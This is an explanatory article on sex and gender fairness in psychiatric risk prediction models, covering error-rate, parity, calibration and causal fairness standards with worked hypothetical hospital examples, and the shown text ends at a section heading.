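# Gender in psychiatric risk models: differences in care and what fairness audits should equalise

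## Psychiatric risk models and the ways of measuring fairness between men and women

A psychiatric risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's chance of a future event, such as an involuntary admission, a readmission or an assault on a ward. Researchers build these models from routine clinical records, hoping that hospitals can use them to step in early with a crisis plan or closer follow-up. Men and women are admitted, medicated and kept in hospital at different rates, and a model trained on these records can carry those differences into its estimates. The usual way to look for them is a fairness audit, which compares a model's predictions and errors between groups.

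An audit needs a standard of fairness. It could require a model to mark the same share of men and women as high risk, to make mistakes about them equally often, or to ensure that a predicted risk of 20% means an actual risk of 20% for both. Each standard sounds fair, but no realistic model can meet all three when the event is more common in one sex than in the other.

### From a record to a flag

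*Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning* (Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built on records from the public psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region. The model predicts, on the last day of each voluntary hospital stay, whether an involuntary admission will begin within the next 180 days. That admission is the model's label, meaning the recorded event it learns to predict. The researchers excluded patients with an involuntary admission in the previous two years, because clinicians already know about those patients and tire of redundant alerts.

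The model has 1,828 predictors for each discharge. They cover age and sex, diagnoses, medication, blood tests, rating scale scores, suicide risk assessments and earlier coercive measures such as restraint or forced medication. More than half of the predictors come from the free text of clinical notes. The word "woman" in those notes was among the more informative text predictors, so such a model can get information about a patient's sex from sources other than the sex field. The data covered about 50,000 discharges, of which 1,672 were followed by an involuntary admission.

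Other models predict different events over different time spans. Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events*, used up to a week of ward data from an Ontario psychiatric hospital to predict whether staff would log an adverse event, such as self-harm or violence, in the next 24 hours. *Predicting One-Year Psychiatric Rehospitalization Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning Methods* concerns readmission within a year. Marafino, Kline-Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, looked for people at high risk of psychotic disorders. Sex is a common predictor in models of adverse events in psychiatric patients, according to the review *The development of early warning scores or alerting systems*.

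The label is always a recorded event. An involuntary admission, for example, reflects both the patient's illness and the clinicians' decisions. Researchers use the term "label bias" when the gap between the recorded event and the underlying need is wider for one sex.

The model estimates a probability for each patient and flags those whose estimate exceeds a threshold the hospital picks. Perfalk and colleagues tested their best model on 6,010 discharges not used to train it, of which 277 led to an involuntary admission, a base rate of 4.6%. With the threshold set to flag 5% of discharges, the model flagged 301. An involuntary admission followed 109 of these, and the other 192 were false alarms. The model missed the remaining 168 admissions.

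Three measures come out of these counts:

- The true positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of actual events that the model flags: 109 of 277, or 39%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-events that it flags: 192 of 5,733, or 3.3%.
- The positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flags that turn out right: 109 of 301, or 36%.

Moving the threshold changes all three, although the model itself stays the same:

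| Share of discharges flagged | Flags | Flags followed by an involuntary admission | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61 | 32 | 11.6% | 0.5% | 52.5% |
| 5% | 301 | 109 | 39.4% | 3.3% | 36.2% |
| 20% | 1,202 | 202 | 72.9% | 17.4% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 3,005 | 250 | 90.3% | 48.1% | 8.3% |

With a high threshold, about half of a model's flags are correct, but it misses nearly nine events in ten. With a low threshold, it catches most events, but most of its flags are false alarms. The true positive rate (the share of events the model flags) is easy to confuse with the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct), but the two can differ widely. In the Dutch model described in *Development of a machine learning model for predicting compulsory psychiatric care*, nine flags in ten were correct, but the model flagged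 only a little over half of the patients who went on to compulsory care.

Researchers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen case with the event than to a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Danish model's AUROC was 0.84.

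### Sex, gender and the single field in the record

Sex is a biological category based on anatomy, genetics and hormones, while gender is the social and psychological identity and role in which a person lives. *An Environmental Scan of Sex and Gender in Electronic Health Records* reports that, for decades, health records have mostly treated the two words as interchangeable names for one binary field. Some systems label this field "sex" and others "gender", and their codes vary, including F, M, 1, 2, U and UNK.

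Suppose a model gives patients with an "M" in the sex or gender field a higher risk of violence. The difference could come from biology, from the way men live and behave, or from the way staff respond to a large man who shouts. An audit cannot separate these explanations using that field alone. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* that a variable for sex often picks up effects of gender, and a variable for gender often picks up effects of sex. Most comparisons of "men" and "women" in this literature compare two values of a field that nobody defined.

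For transgender patients, the field may hold the sex registered at birth, the gender in which the patient lives, or different values in different systems. For non-binary patients, neither "male" nor "female" is right. These errors have clinical effects. In *Experiences of Transgender People Reviewing Their Electronic Health Records, a Qualitative Study*, a 22-year-old man said his laboratory results always looked slightly abnormal because the system compared them with female ranges. Other participants found that their old names and gender markers came back after they had corrected them, because one system had passed outdated entries to another.

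An audit that sorts patients by this field puts some of them in the wrong group and cannot assess them as a separate group. Better fields exist but are often left blank. US rules issued in 2015 required certain certified record systems to include fields for sexual orientation and gender identity. *Implementation of Gender Identity and Assigned Sex at Birth Data Collection* (Thompson, Kronk and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 49,314 patients with unplanned admissions to one urban academic centre during 2020 and found that about a quarter included gender identity.

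Some researchers try to fill the gap by inferring gender from diagnosis codes, hormone prescriptions and surgical procedures. *When algorithms infer gender* objects that this method finds only people whose care follows a pattern that billing codes can record, and that many of the codes derive from classifications that treated gender diversity as a mental illness. A transgender patient who has never sought hormones or surgery could easily have none of these codes in their record.

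The Ontario study illustrates how unsettled the categories remain, even in new work. Its patient description divides sex into female, male and "other", with 32 patients in the "other" group for the 2024 evaluation, but its results are given for female, male and "intersex" patients. The last two labels are not equivalent, because intersex people have bodily sex characteristics that do not fit the usual male or female pattern, while "other" could cover almost anyone. With 32 patients, any error rate for the group would also depend on just a few events.

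### Four standards and one invented hospital

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 male and 1,000 female patients. Over the next six months 200 of the men and 100 of the women will have an involuntary admission, so the base rates are 20% and 10%. The hospital's model has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% for both sexes.

The model flags 120 of the 200 men who will have the event and 80 of the 800 who will not, so 60% of its 200 flags for men are correct. It flags 60 of the 100 women who will have the event and 90 of the 900 who will not, so 40% of its 150 flags for women are correct.

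This model has equal error rates for men and women, a standard that computer scientists call equalised odds. Among patients heading for an involuntary admission, women and men are equally likely to be flagged. Among those who are not, women and men are equally likely to be flagged by mistake. (A looser version, equality of opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.) The model still flags 20% of the men and 15% of the women, and most of its flags on women are wrong. It does not treat women worse in individual cases. These results arise because a smaller share of women than men are heading for an involuntary admission.

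If the hospital wants equal prediction rates, meaning that the model flags the same share of men and women (demographic or statistical parity), it can lower the threshold for women until the model flags 200 of them. The 50 additional women had estimates just under the old threshold, so they are at lower risk than the women already flagged, and 10 of them will have the event. The positive predictive value for women falls to 35%. Their true positive rate rises to 70% and their false positive rate to 14.4% (130 of 900), so men and women no longer have equal error rates.

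Or suppose the hospital wants flags to be equally reliable for both sexes, which is called predictive parity, or equal positive predictive value. It raises the threshold for women until 60% of their flags are correct. If that happens at 50 flags, 30 are correct, and the model now misses 70 of the 100 women it should have flagged.

| | Men | Women, equal error rates | Women, equal prediction rates | Women, equal positive predictive value |
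|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Flagged, with the event | 120 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Missed events | 80 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 40% | 35% | 60% |

The number of women flagged ranges from 50 to 200 across the columns, although the patients and model are the same and each column uses a defensible definition of equality.

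Calibration applies to the risk estimates themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a risk of 20%, about 20% have the event. As a fairness standard, calibration must hold within each sex, so that a clinician can read "20%" as the same risk for a man or a woman. A model can be calibrated by race but not by gender. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) mentions early findings of this kind for a risk score that United States federal courts use after conviction.

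A model can be calibrated for both sexes without being useful or having equal positive predictive values. In the invented hospital, a model that gave every man 20% and every woman 10% would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help a clinician identify which men or which women were at higher risk. If the men's estimates above a 30% threshold clustered around 60% and the women's around 35%, flags would be right more often for men even though every estimate was accurate. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that members of a group whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme estimates, so few of them reach the top of a list ranked by risk. If women's records happened to be less informative than men's, a hospital that picked the highest scores would tend to pass over high-risk women.

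### The two meanings of "equal outcomes"

"Equal outcomes" can mean two things. In computer science, a model's outcome is often its decision, so equal outcomes are equal prediction rates. In medicine, an outcome is what happens to the patient, so equal outcomes are equal health results, such as men and women coming to harm at the same rate after the hospital starts using the model. A hospital could flag 200 men and 200 women without improving the women's health, if the flags led to nothing useful for them.

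*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* treats both the model's output and the results of its use as matters of fairness. Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, list ways machine learning can widen disparities in health care. One is the interaction of predictions with clinicians and patients, which a comparison of the model's flags for men and women cannot detect.

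*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) collected 63 fairness measures from 42 papers and found that existing measures reveal little about effects on patients. Only one, subgroup net benefit, was explicitly a measure of clinical usefulness. It counts each correct flag in a group as a gain and each false alarm as a loss, weighted by how many false alarms a hospital would accept for one correct flag. If the invented hospital acts on any risk of 20% or more, it accepts four false alarms for each correct flag. Flagging the 50 extra women then adds 10 correct flags and 40 false alarms, which cancel exactly. By this measure, the move to equal prediction rates neither helps nor harms women as a group. It would be a net benefit if the hospital accepted ten false alarms per correct flag, and a net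 harm if it accepted only two.

Even that figure is an estimate of what good decisions would be worth. To learn what happened to patients, somebody has to follow them.

### Why no realistic model can be equal on every measure

The conflict in the invented hospital has nothing to do with the particular numbers. Call the base rate p and imagine N patients. The correct flags number TPR × p × N, where TPR is the true positive rate. The false alarms number FPR × (1 − p) × N, where FPR is the false positive rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, so the ratio of false alarms to correct flags must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV:

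FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Rearranged, this gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova published this equation in a slightly different notation. For the men in the example, 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 gives a false positive rate of 0.10. For the women, 0.111 × 1.5 × 0.6 also gives 0.10. If the women must also have the men's positive predictive value of 60%, with the true positive rate still at 60% for both sexes, their false positive rate falls to 4.4%, against 10% for the men. When base rates differ, a model that equalises any two of these three measures between the sexes must differ on the third. The only exceptions are a model that catches nobody and one that raises no false alarms. The Danish model did raise false alarms, and even at its most cautious threshold nearly half its flags were wrong.

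Equal prediction rates also conflict with equal error rates when one group has more events. If a model has equal error rates and predicts better than chance, it flags a larger share of the group with more events. Even a perfect model would flag 200 men and 100 women. And if the hospital wanted 200 flags for each sex, with 60% of them correct, 120 of the flagged women would need to have the event, but only 100 women do.

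Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had shown that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to be rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with that gap, a score with equal positive predictive values had to have unequal error rates.

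Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result that needs no threshold. They considered three conditions: estimates are calibrated within each group, the average estimate for people who have the event is the same across groups, and so is the average for people who do not. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

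The invented hospital shows why. If the estimates are calibrated for each sex, the men's must add up to 200 and the women's to 100, the numbers who have the event. Suppose that both men and women who have the event get an average estimate of 50%. The 200 men with the event then account for 100 of the men's total, leaving 100 across the other 800 men, an average of 12.5%. The 100 women with the event account for 50 of the women's total, leaving 50 across the other 900 women, an average of 5.6%. Men without an involuntary admission therefore have more than twice the average estimated risk of women without one. Better prediction lowers both averages, but they are equal only when both are zero.

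Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of the two exceptions. They note that the result holds regardless of who or what produces the scores, so it would also apply to a panel of psychiatrists who wrote down percentages.

In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) illustrate the problem with two groups of 100 patients, with event rates of 20% and 30%. A test that flags 80% of patients who have an event (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of those who don't (its specificity) has a positive predictive value of 50% in the first group and about 63% in the second. For positive and negative results to mean the same in both groups, the false positive rate in the second would have to rise from 20% to about 39%. Paulus and Kent also conclude that a well-calibrated model with a single threshold never has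 the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups with different event rates.

How much this matters in practice depends on the gap between the base rates. If they are 10% and 11%, and both sexes have a true positive rate of 60% and a positive predictive value of 40%, the false positive rates are 10% and 11.1%, a difference that would worry few hospitals. With base rates of 10% and 20%, the choice of standard changes who gets flagged. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the theorems do not determine which standard to give up. They also take the base rate p as given, although it is the recorded rate and includes any label bias.

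### How often studies report fairness at all

Most clinical prediction studies never make this choice. Rountree and colleagues searched high-impact journals for highly cited models of heart disease published between 2013 and 2023 and of COVID-19 published between 2021 and 2023. None of the 45 articles they found used a fairness measure. Comparisons of AUROC between groups were fairly common, but the articles rarely discussed what a difference would mean for fairness. Eight of the 45 built separate models for men and women. The review covers only prominent papers on two diseases, so its findings can't be generalised to medicine as a whole.

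Reviews in other specialities found only a little more. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, 8 of 121 studies reported performance by group or tried to reduce bias, and 105 did not mention equity. None of the 17 studies in *Risk prediction models for postoperative infections in patients with hip fractures* described a method for addressing fairness. *Sex bias consideration in healthcare machine-learning research* (Talwar, Turner and colleagues, 2025) looked specifically at sex in 52 papers on rheumatoid arthritis. Women outnumbered men among the participants in 51 of them, and 42 did not acknowledge a possible sex bias.

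Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* that TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 version of the main reporting guideline for these models, now recommends that researchers address fairness, but that adherence to such guidelines has historically been very poor. They also warn that researchers use the names of fairness measures loosely, and advise readers to check which quantity a study compares.

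That advice applies to the psychiatric models above. Perfalk and colleagues, who followed TRIPOD+AI, examined their model's performance by sex and attributed the variation to minor differences in the samples. Dolatabadi and colleagues report the AUROC and true positive rate for each sex in their main results, but not the false positive rate or positive predictive value. Readers can therefore check equality of opportunity, but not whether the model's error rates are equal or its flags equally reliable for men and women.

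## The case for equal prediction rates

An auditor who checks for equal prediction rates ignores what later happened to the patients. Supporters of the standard consider this its main advantage, because the outcomes in psychiatric records are partly decisions that clinicians made about men and women. If those decisions were unfair, a model scored against them can be no fairer than the decisions were.

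### Measures that a perfect copy of the past would pass

Suppose that men and women in the invented hospital need intensive help equally often, 150 in every 1,000, but clinicians involuntarily admit 200 men and 100 women because they see agitation as dangerous in a man and as distress in a woman. A model that predicted these admissions perfectly would flag those 200 men and 100 women. For both sexes, its true positive rate would be 100%, its false positive rate would be zero and all its flags would be correct. It would pass an audit for equal error rates, equal positive predictive value or calibration. It would also miss at least 50 women who need intensive help and flag at least 50 men who don't.

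Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a perfect copy of the recorded labels always satisfies it. Of 20 measures listed in a 2018 review, they count 13 as bias preserving, two of them only if the perfect predictions do not rely on the protected attribute. The 13 include equal error rates, equal positive predictive value and calibration, but not equal prediction rates, because the perfect copy flags twice as many men as women.

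The impossibility theorems seem less striking on this view, because they make an exception for perfect prediction, and a model that reproduced the record perfectly would meet all the bias-preserving measures at once. A hospital choosing among those measures is therefore deciding how to distribute a model's mistakes between men and women, where a mistake is any prediction that differs from the record.

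Wachter and colleagues open with the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020 after A-level exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It adjusted students' grades to fit their schools' past results. The algorithm worked as its designers intended, but strong students at schools with weak results got lower grades than they deserved, and poorer and minority students lost out disproportionately.

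"Bias preserving" is a slightly loaded term, because Wachter and colleagues define social bias neutrally, as any systematic preference for making positive decisions about one group. A bias preserving measure can therefore preserve justified differences. If men in the invented hospital did need help twice as often as women, a model should flag them twice as often. The argument for equal rates depends on a reason to distrust the record, and Wachter and colleagues argue that developers should presume that past inequality exists unless someone disproves or justifies it. They base this on European Union non-discrimination law, which they read as aiming to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination, and they provide a four-question checklist for choosing a measure. Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law: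 Why the Law is not a Decision Tree*, are warier of using the law to choose a measure in this way. They argue that computer scientists and lawyers both often leave their moral assumptions unstated.

Another advantage of equal prediction rates is that a hospital can check them on the day it starts using a model. It must wait for outcomes to check error rates, and using the model may distort those outcomes. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Similarly, a psychiatric patient whom a model flags may get a crisis plan and avoid admission because of it, and the audit would then count a useful flag as a false alarm.

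Equal prediction rates can correct the number of women flagged, but they don't ensure that the model flags the right women. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold for women until the model flags 150 of them. Because the ranking is still based on past decisions, the 50 women added are the ones who next most resemble women whom clinicians admitted in the past. They may or may not be the 50 whom clinicians overlooked.

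### The four-fifths rule

Two rates are almost never exactly equal, so this standard needs a tolerance. The best-known tolerance comes from US employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required intelligence tests and high school diplomas. The requirements did not mention race, but they held back Black workers disproportionately and had little to do with the jobs. Lawyers say a neutral-looking rule has a "disparate impact" when it harms one group more than others. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that, under federal guidelines, a group shows such an impact if its selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often.

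Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned this four-fifths rule into a test for algorithms:

share of the disadvantaged group selected / share of the other group selected ≤ 0.8

The invented hospital's original model, which had equal error rates, flagged 15% of women and 20% of men, a ratio of 0.75, so it fails the rule. But the rule concerns selection for something people want, such as a job. If a flag leads to closer surveillance or forced medication, the favourable result is not being flagged. That happens to 80% of men and 85% of women, a ratio of 0.94, so the same model passes. Anyone applying the rule to a psychiatric model must therefore first decide whether a flag is a benefit or a burden.

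The rule is also cruder than its frequent use in computer science suggests. If an employer picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio of 0.75 fails the rule, though picking one more woman would have closed the gap. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) notes that the guidelines make exceptions for small numbers and for differences that are not statistically significant. According to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), courts favour significance tests over the rule, and a claimant must also show a causal link. Even a proven disparate impact can be lawful if the employer shows a business necessity. The National Law Review reports that the US employment regulator plans to rescind the guidelines.

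Feldman and colleagues made a further point that matters more for psychiatry, about models that never see the sex field. They measured how well someone could guess a person's sex from the remaining data, using the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates for men and for women. Pure guessing gives 50%. They proved that a model can breach the four-fifths rule only if this error can be brought down to

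1/2 − β/8

where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that the model selects. With 15% of women flagged, the limit is 48.1%. If nobody can guess sex from the records with an error that low, no model that uses them and flags 15% of women can breach the rule. Psychiatric records will rarely be so uninformative, as the word "woman" in the Danish clinical notes illustrates.

Feldman and colleagues therefore proposed altering the other data until they no longer reveal sex. Each person keeps their rank within their own sex, but both sexes get the same spread of values. In their invented example, women average 550 on a test and men 400. A woman with 750 and a man with 500, both at the 95th percentile for their sex, both get 625. A developer can also alter the data only partially, since the full repair tends to make predictions less accurate. Feldman and colleagues add that losing accuracy may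 be welcome if it came from copying discriminatory decisions.

This repair, applied to a symptom scale, would treat the most severely ill 5% of women and the most severely ill 5% of men as equally ill. That is a good correction if the scale understates women's illness and the sexes are equally ill, but it erases a real difference if one sex is more ill.

### If men and women differ in need

The main objection to equal rates is that they can harm the group they are meant to help. When the invented hospital flagged 50 extra women to match the men, only 10 of them went on to have an involuntary admission. If that record is accurate, the other 40 got attention they did not need, which in psychiatry may mean unwanted visits or drugs with side effects. Wachter and colleagues concede the general point with an example from lending. If a bank lends to every group at the same rate, and past discrimination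 has left one group with lower pay, more people in that group may borrow more than they can repay and go bankrupt, which makes the inequality worse.

Equalising prediction rates can also wrong the people who lose a place as a result. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) cites a Supreme Court ruling in favour of firefighters who stood to benefit from an objective test. The Court held that dropping the test solely because groups passed at different rates violated the firefighters' rights.

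Supporters of equal rates have a good reply, which is to compare only similar patients. The model then has to flag men and women with the same condition equally often, and it isn't penalised if the condition is more common in one group. Computer scientists call this conditional demographic parity. Faisal Kamiran and colleagues proposed it in 2013, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell took it up in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) as a standard form of statistical evidence for European discrimination cases.

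Their definition applies to a set of patients who share attributes R, such as a diagnosis. A is women's share of the patients in that set who got the favourable decision, and D is their share of those who got the unfavourable one. If D is larger than A, the set shows conditional demographic disparity against women. If A equals D for every choice of R, there is parity, which amounts to selecting the same percentage of men and women within each set.

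The classic case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. In published figures for six departments, women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. After adjusting for department, women made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a slight difference in their favour.

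Now take 300 women and 300 men in an invented psychiatric service, some of whom get a sedative. (It could be a benzodiazepine, the drug class in a Utrecht study of gender bias in a psychiatric model.)

| Diagnosis | Women | Women given the drug | Men | Men given the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Psychosis | 100 | 20 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| All | 300 | 120 (40%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |

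The men's overall prescription rate is three quarters of the women's, so a model that copied these prescriptions would fail the four-fifths rule. But within each diagnosis, men and women get the drug at the same rate. Women make up two thirds of the anxiety patients and one third of the patients with psychosis, both among those who got the drug and among those who didn't.

Forcing the overall rates to match would do harm here, because similar patients would be treated differently based on their sex. To raise the men's rate to 40% without giving the drug to more people with psychosis, the service would have to give it to 80 of the 100 men with anxiety, compared with half of the women with anxiety. Conditional parity looks clearly better, as long as the diagnoses are right.

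### What adjusting for diagnosis can hide

Suppose some of the women's diagnoses are wrong. In this service, one third of both men and women have anxiety and two thirds have psychosis. Clinicians diagnose the men correctly but overdiagnose anxiety in women, and 100 of the 200 women diagnosed with anxiety actually have psychosis.

The table above stays the same, but the comparison with men changes when the women are grouped by the condition they actually have. Of the 100 women with anxiety, 50 get the drug, the same rate as for men. Of the 200 women with psychosis, 100 have the wrong diagnosis and 50 of them get the drug, while 100 have the right diagnosis and 20 of them get it. In total, 70 of the 200 women with psychosis (35%) get the drug, compared with 20% of men with psychosis. With correct diagnoses, 90 women would have got the drug instead of 120, the same number as men.

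An auditor who adjusted for diagnosis would report that men and women were treated equally. An auditor who made no adjustment would find the gap of 10 percentage points, but could not tell this service from the one with accurate diagnoses. Evidence on whether men and women with similar needs get different care therefore matters as much as the fairness formula.

Wachter and colleagues point out that equal error rates are also a form of conditional parity, one that adjusts for the recorded outcome. On this view, much of the dispute between fairness measures is about which differences between men and women an auditor should accept as given. An auditor who wants equal overall rates accepts none, one who adjusts for diagnosis trusts the diagnoses, and one who demands equal error rates trusts the recorded outcomes.

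A developer could adjust for whichever variable makes the gap disappear. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing the figures along with the variables used, so that others can object. Conversely, a critic who searches every combination of age, diagnosis and ward will find some small group with a disparity by chance. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* therefore recommends pooling results across groups unless there was already good reason to suspect a disparity in a particular one.

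### Splitting the gap into causal paths

Some researchers try to settle the question by asking how sex affected the decision. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute along causal paths that people consider unacceptable. In their example of a construction firm, gender may influence hiring through a strength test, which is reasonable for that job, but not directly or through the number of children an applicant has. For an accounting job, the strength test would be unacceptable too. Somebody has to decide which paths are acceptable, because this cannot be learned from the data.

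Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, sort the variables into four kinds: the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators (which the attribute may influence) and confounders (which are associated with the attribute but not caused by it). A gap between men and women then has up to three parts:

- The direct part is the effect of sex on the decision while everything else about the patient stays the same. Researchers who send employers identical CVs under different names are measuring a direct effect, in their case of race.
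- The indirect part runs through mediators such as diagnosis.
- The spurious part comes from confounders such as age. If the women at a hospital happen to be older than the men, and older patients get the drug more often, some of the gap reflects age. Being a woman did not make anyone older.

Leave age aside and write T(s, D(s′)) for the treatment a patient would get if the prescriber treated them as sex s, while their diagnosis was the one they would have received as sex s′. With E for the average over patients, the direct and indirect effects of being a woman are:

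direct effect = E[T(woman, D(man))] − E[T(man, D(man))]

indirect effect = E[T(woman, D(woman))] − E[T(woman, D(man))]

The middle quantity, T(woman, D(man)), combines the prescribing rates for women with the men's mix of diagnoses. In the invented service it is one third of 50% plus two thirds of 20%, or 30%. The direct effect is 30% − 30% = 0, and the indirect effect is 40% − 30%, or 10 percentage points, so the whole gap comes from the difference in diagnoses.

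Plečko and Bareinboim use the same arithmetic to show why a gap alone proves little. In their simplified model of Berkeley admissions, being male raises the chance of applying to a science department by λ, applying to science raises the chance of admission by β, and being male directly raises the chance of admission by α. The total gap is α + λβ. If α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the gap is 14 percentage points, all due to the choice of department. The gap is the same size if α = 0.14 and β = 0, but all of it is then due to direct discrimination.

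This still does not solve the problem of the wrong diagnoses, because the indirect effect is 10 points in both versions of the psychiatric service. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) makes the general criticism that an indirect effect lumps fair and unfair paths together. Separating them takes a finer diagram, with symptoms, diagnosis and the clinician's judgement as separate steps:

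| Path | What it would mean | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| sex → symptoms → diagnosis → judgement → treatment | More women have anxiety, and clinicians diagnose and treat it | Usually |
| sex → symptoms → judgement → treatment | Clinicians respond to how ill the patient is, beyond the diagnosis | Usually |
| sex → diagnosis → judgement → treatment | Men and women with the same symptoms get different diagnoses | No |
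| sex → judgement → treatment | Men and women with the same symptoms and diagnosis get different treatment | Not usually, though pregnancy can be a medical reason |

The first two paths go through symptoms and the last two bypass them. The unacceptable effect is therefore the difference in treatment between men and women with the same symptoms, averaged over the symptoms that men have:

unacceptable effect = Σ [P(treatment | woman, m) − P(treatment | man, m)] × P(m | man)

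Here m is a type of symptom, and the sum runs over all types. In a service where diagnoses are accurate, men and women with the same symptoms get the drug equally often, so the effect is zero. In a service where clinicians mistake women's psychosis for anxiety, the difference in how often men and women get the drug is zero for those with anxiety and 15 points for those with psychosis. Two thirds of the men have psychosis, so the effect is 10 points, which is the entire gap. The two services look identical in the records, but measuring symptoms distinguishes them.

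Once researchers have estimated the separate effects, they can try to remove only the unacceptable ones. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) defines a standard under which the effect along a path must be zero unless the path counts as a business necessity. Equal overall rates don't guarantee this, because effects can cancel each other. If the service with honest diagnoses gave the drug to 80% of men with anxiety, the total gap would be zero, but only because a direct effect of minus 10 points for women cancelled the indirect effect of plus 10. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a model to equalise overall rates almost never ensures that the separate effects disappear.

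Nabi and Shpitser look for a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the real data in which the unacceptable effect is within a chosen limit. The model then makes its predictions as if patients came from that world. They tried this on records behind COMPAS, the American reoffending score, treating earlier convictions as an acceptable path and a direct effect of race as an unacceptable one. In an ordinary model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3. When they kept that figure between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. When they instead deleted race from the model, accuracy fell to 64.0%.

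The loss was small, but the method has a less obvious drawback. Real patients do not come from the fair world, so the model has to leave out some of the information about them and average over the possibilities instead. In the service with the wrong diagnoses, it might leave out a woman's recorded diagnosis, which would help the women whom clinicians had misdiagnosed but lose useful information about the rest.

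### What the estimates depend on

Estimating any of these effects from the records requires assumptions. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that even unlimited observational data are almost never enough on their own, because nobody observes the same patient both as a man and as a woman.

Researchers first have to get the diagram right. Their riskiest assumptions are the arrows they leave out, because omitting an arrow rules out an effect, while including one only allows for a possible effect. The table of paths above omits patients' wishes. If men turn the drug down more often than women with the same symptoms, the formula will count their refusals as unequal treatment by clinicians.

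They must also assume that they have measured every important shared cause. Childhood trauma, for example, could affect both a patient's symptoms and the choice of drug. Nabi and Shpitser point out that gender is in effect randomised at conception, so nothing earlier can confound its effects in the population as a whole. But hospital records cover only people who reached the hospital. If men tend to come later and sicker, a man and a woman with the same recorded symptoms may not be equally ill.

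Separating the acceptable paths from the unacceptable ones also depends on measuring symptoms accurately. In the invented service, a researcher knew who had psychosis. In a real one, symptom scores often come from clinicians, possibly the same ones who made the diagnosis. If they underrate psychotic symptoms in women, the bias appears in the symptom scores instead of the diagnosis, and the analysis counts it as part of the acceptable paths.

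*Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that the finer a causal question is, the more likely researchers are to need extra assumptions to answer it. Nabi and Shpitser reject deleting arrows from a causal diagram just to make an effect possible to estimate. They would rather have "failure today and a better method tomorrow" than a correction that leaves discrimination in place.

They suggest collecting the missing variable or a reliable stand-in for it. Failing that, researchers can estimate a broader effect that includes the unacceptable paths along with some others, and use it as an upper limit. This works only if all the paths push in the same direction, since opposite effects could cancel. The last resort is to calculate a range of possible values for the effect. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) develops this approach for causal fairness measures. A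 range of 2 to 9 points for the sedative would establish that clinicians gave it to women more readily than to men with the same symptoms, but a range of −3 to 9 would not establish even the direction of the difference.

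## The case for equal error rates

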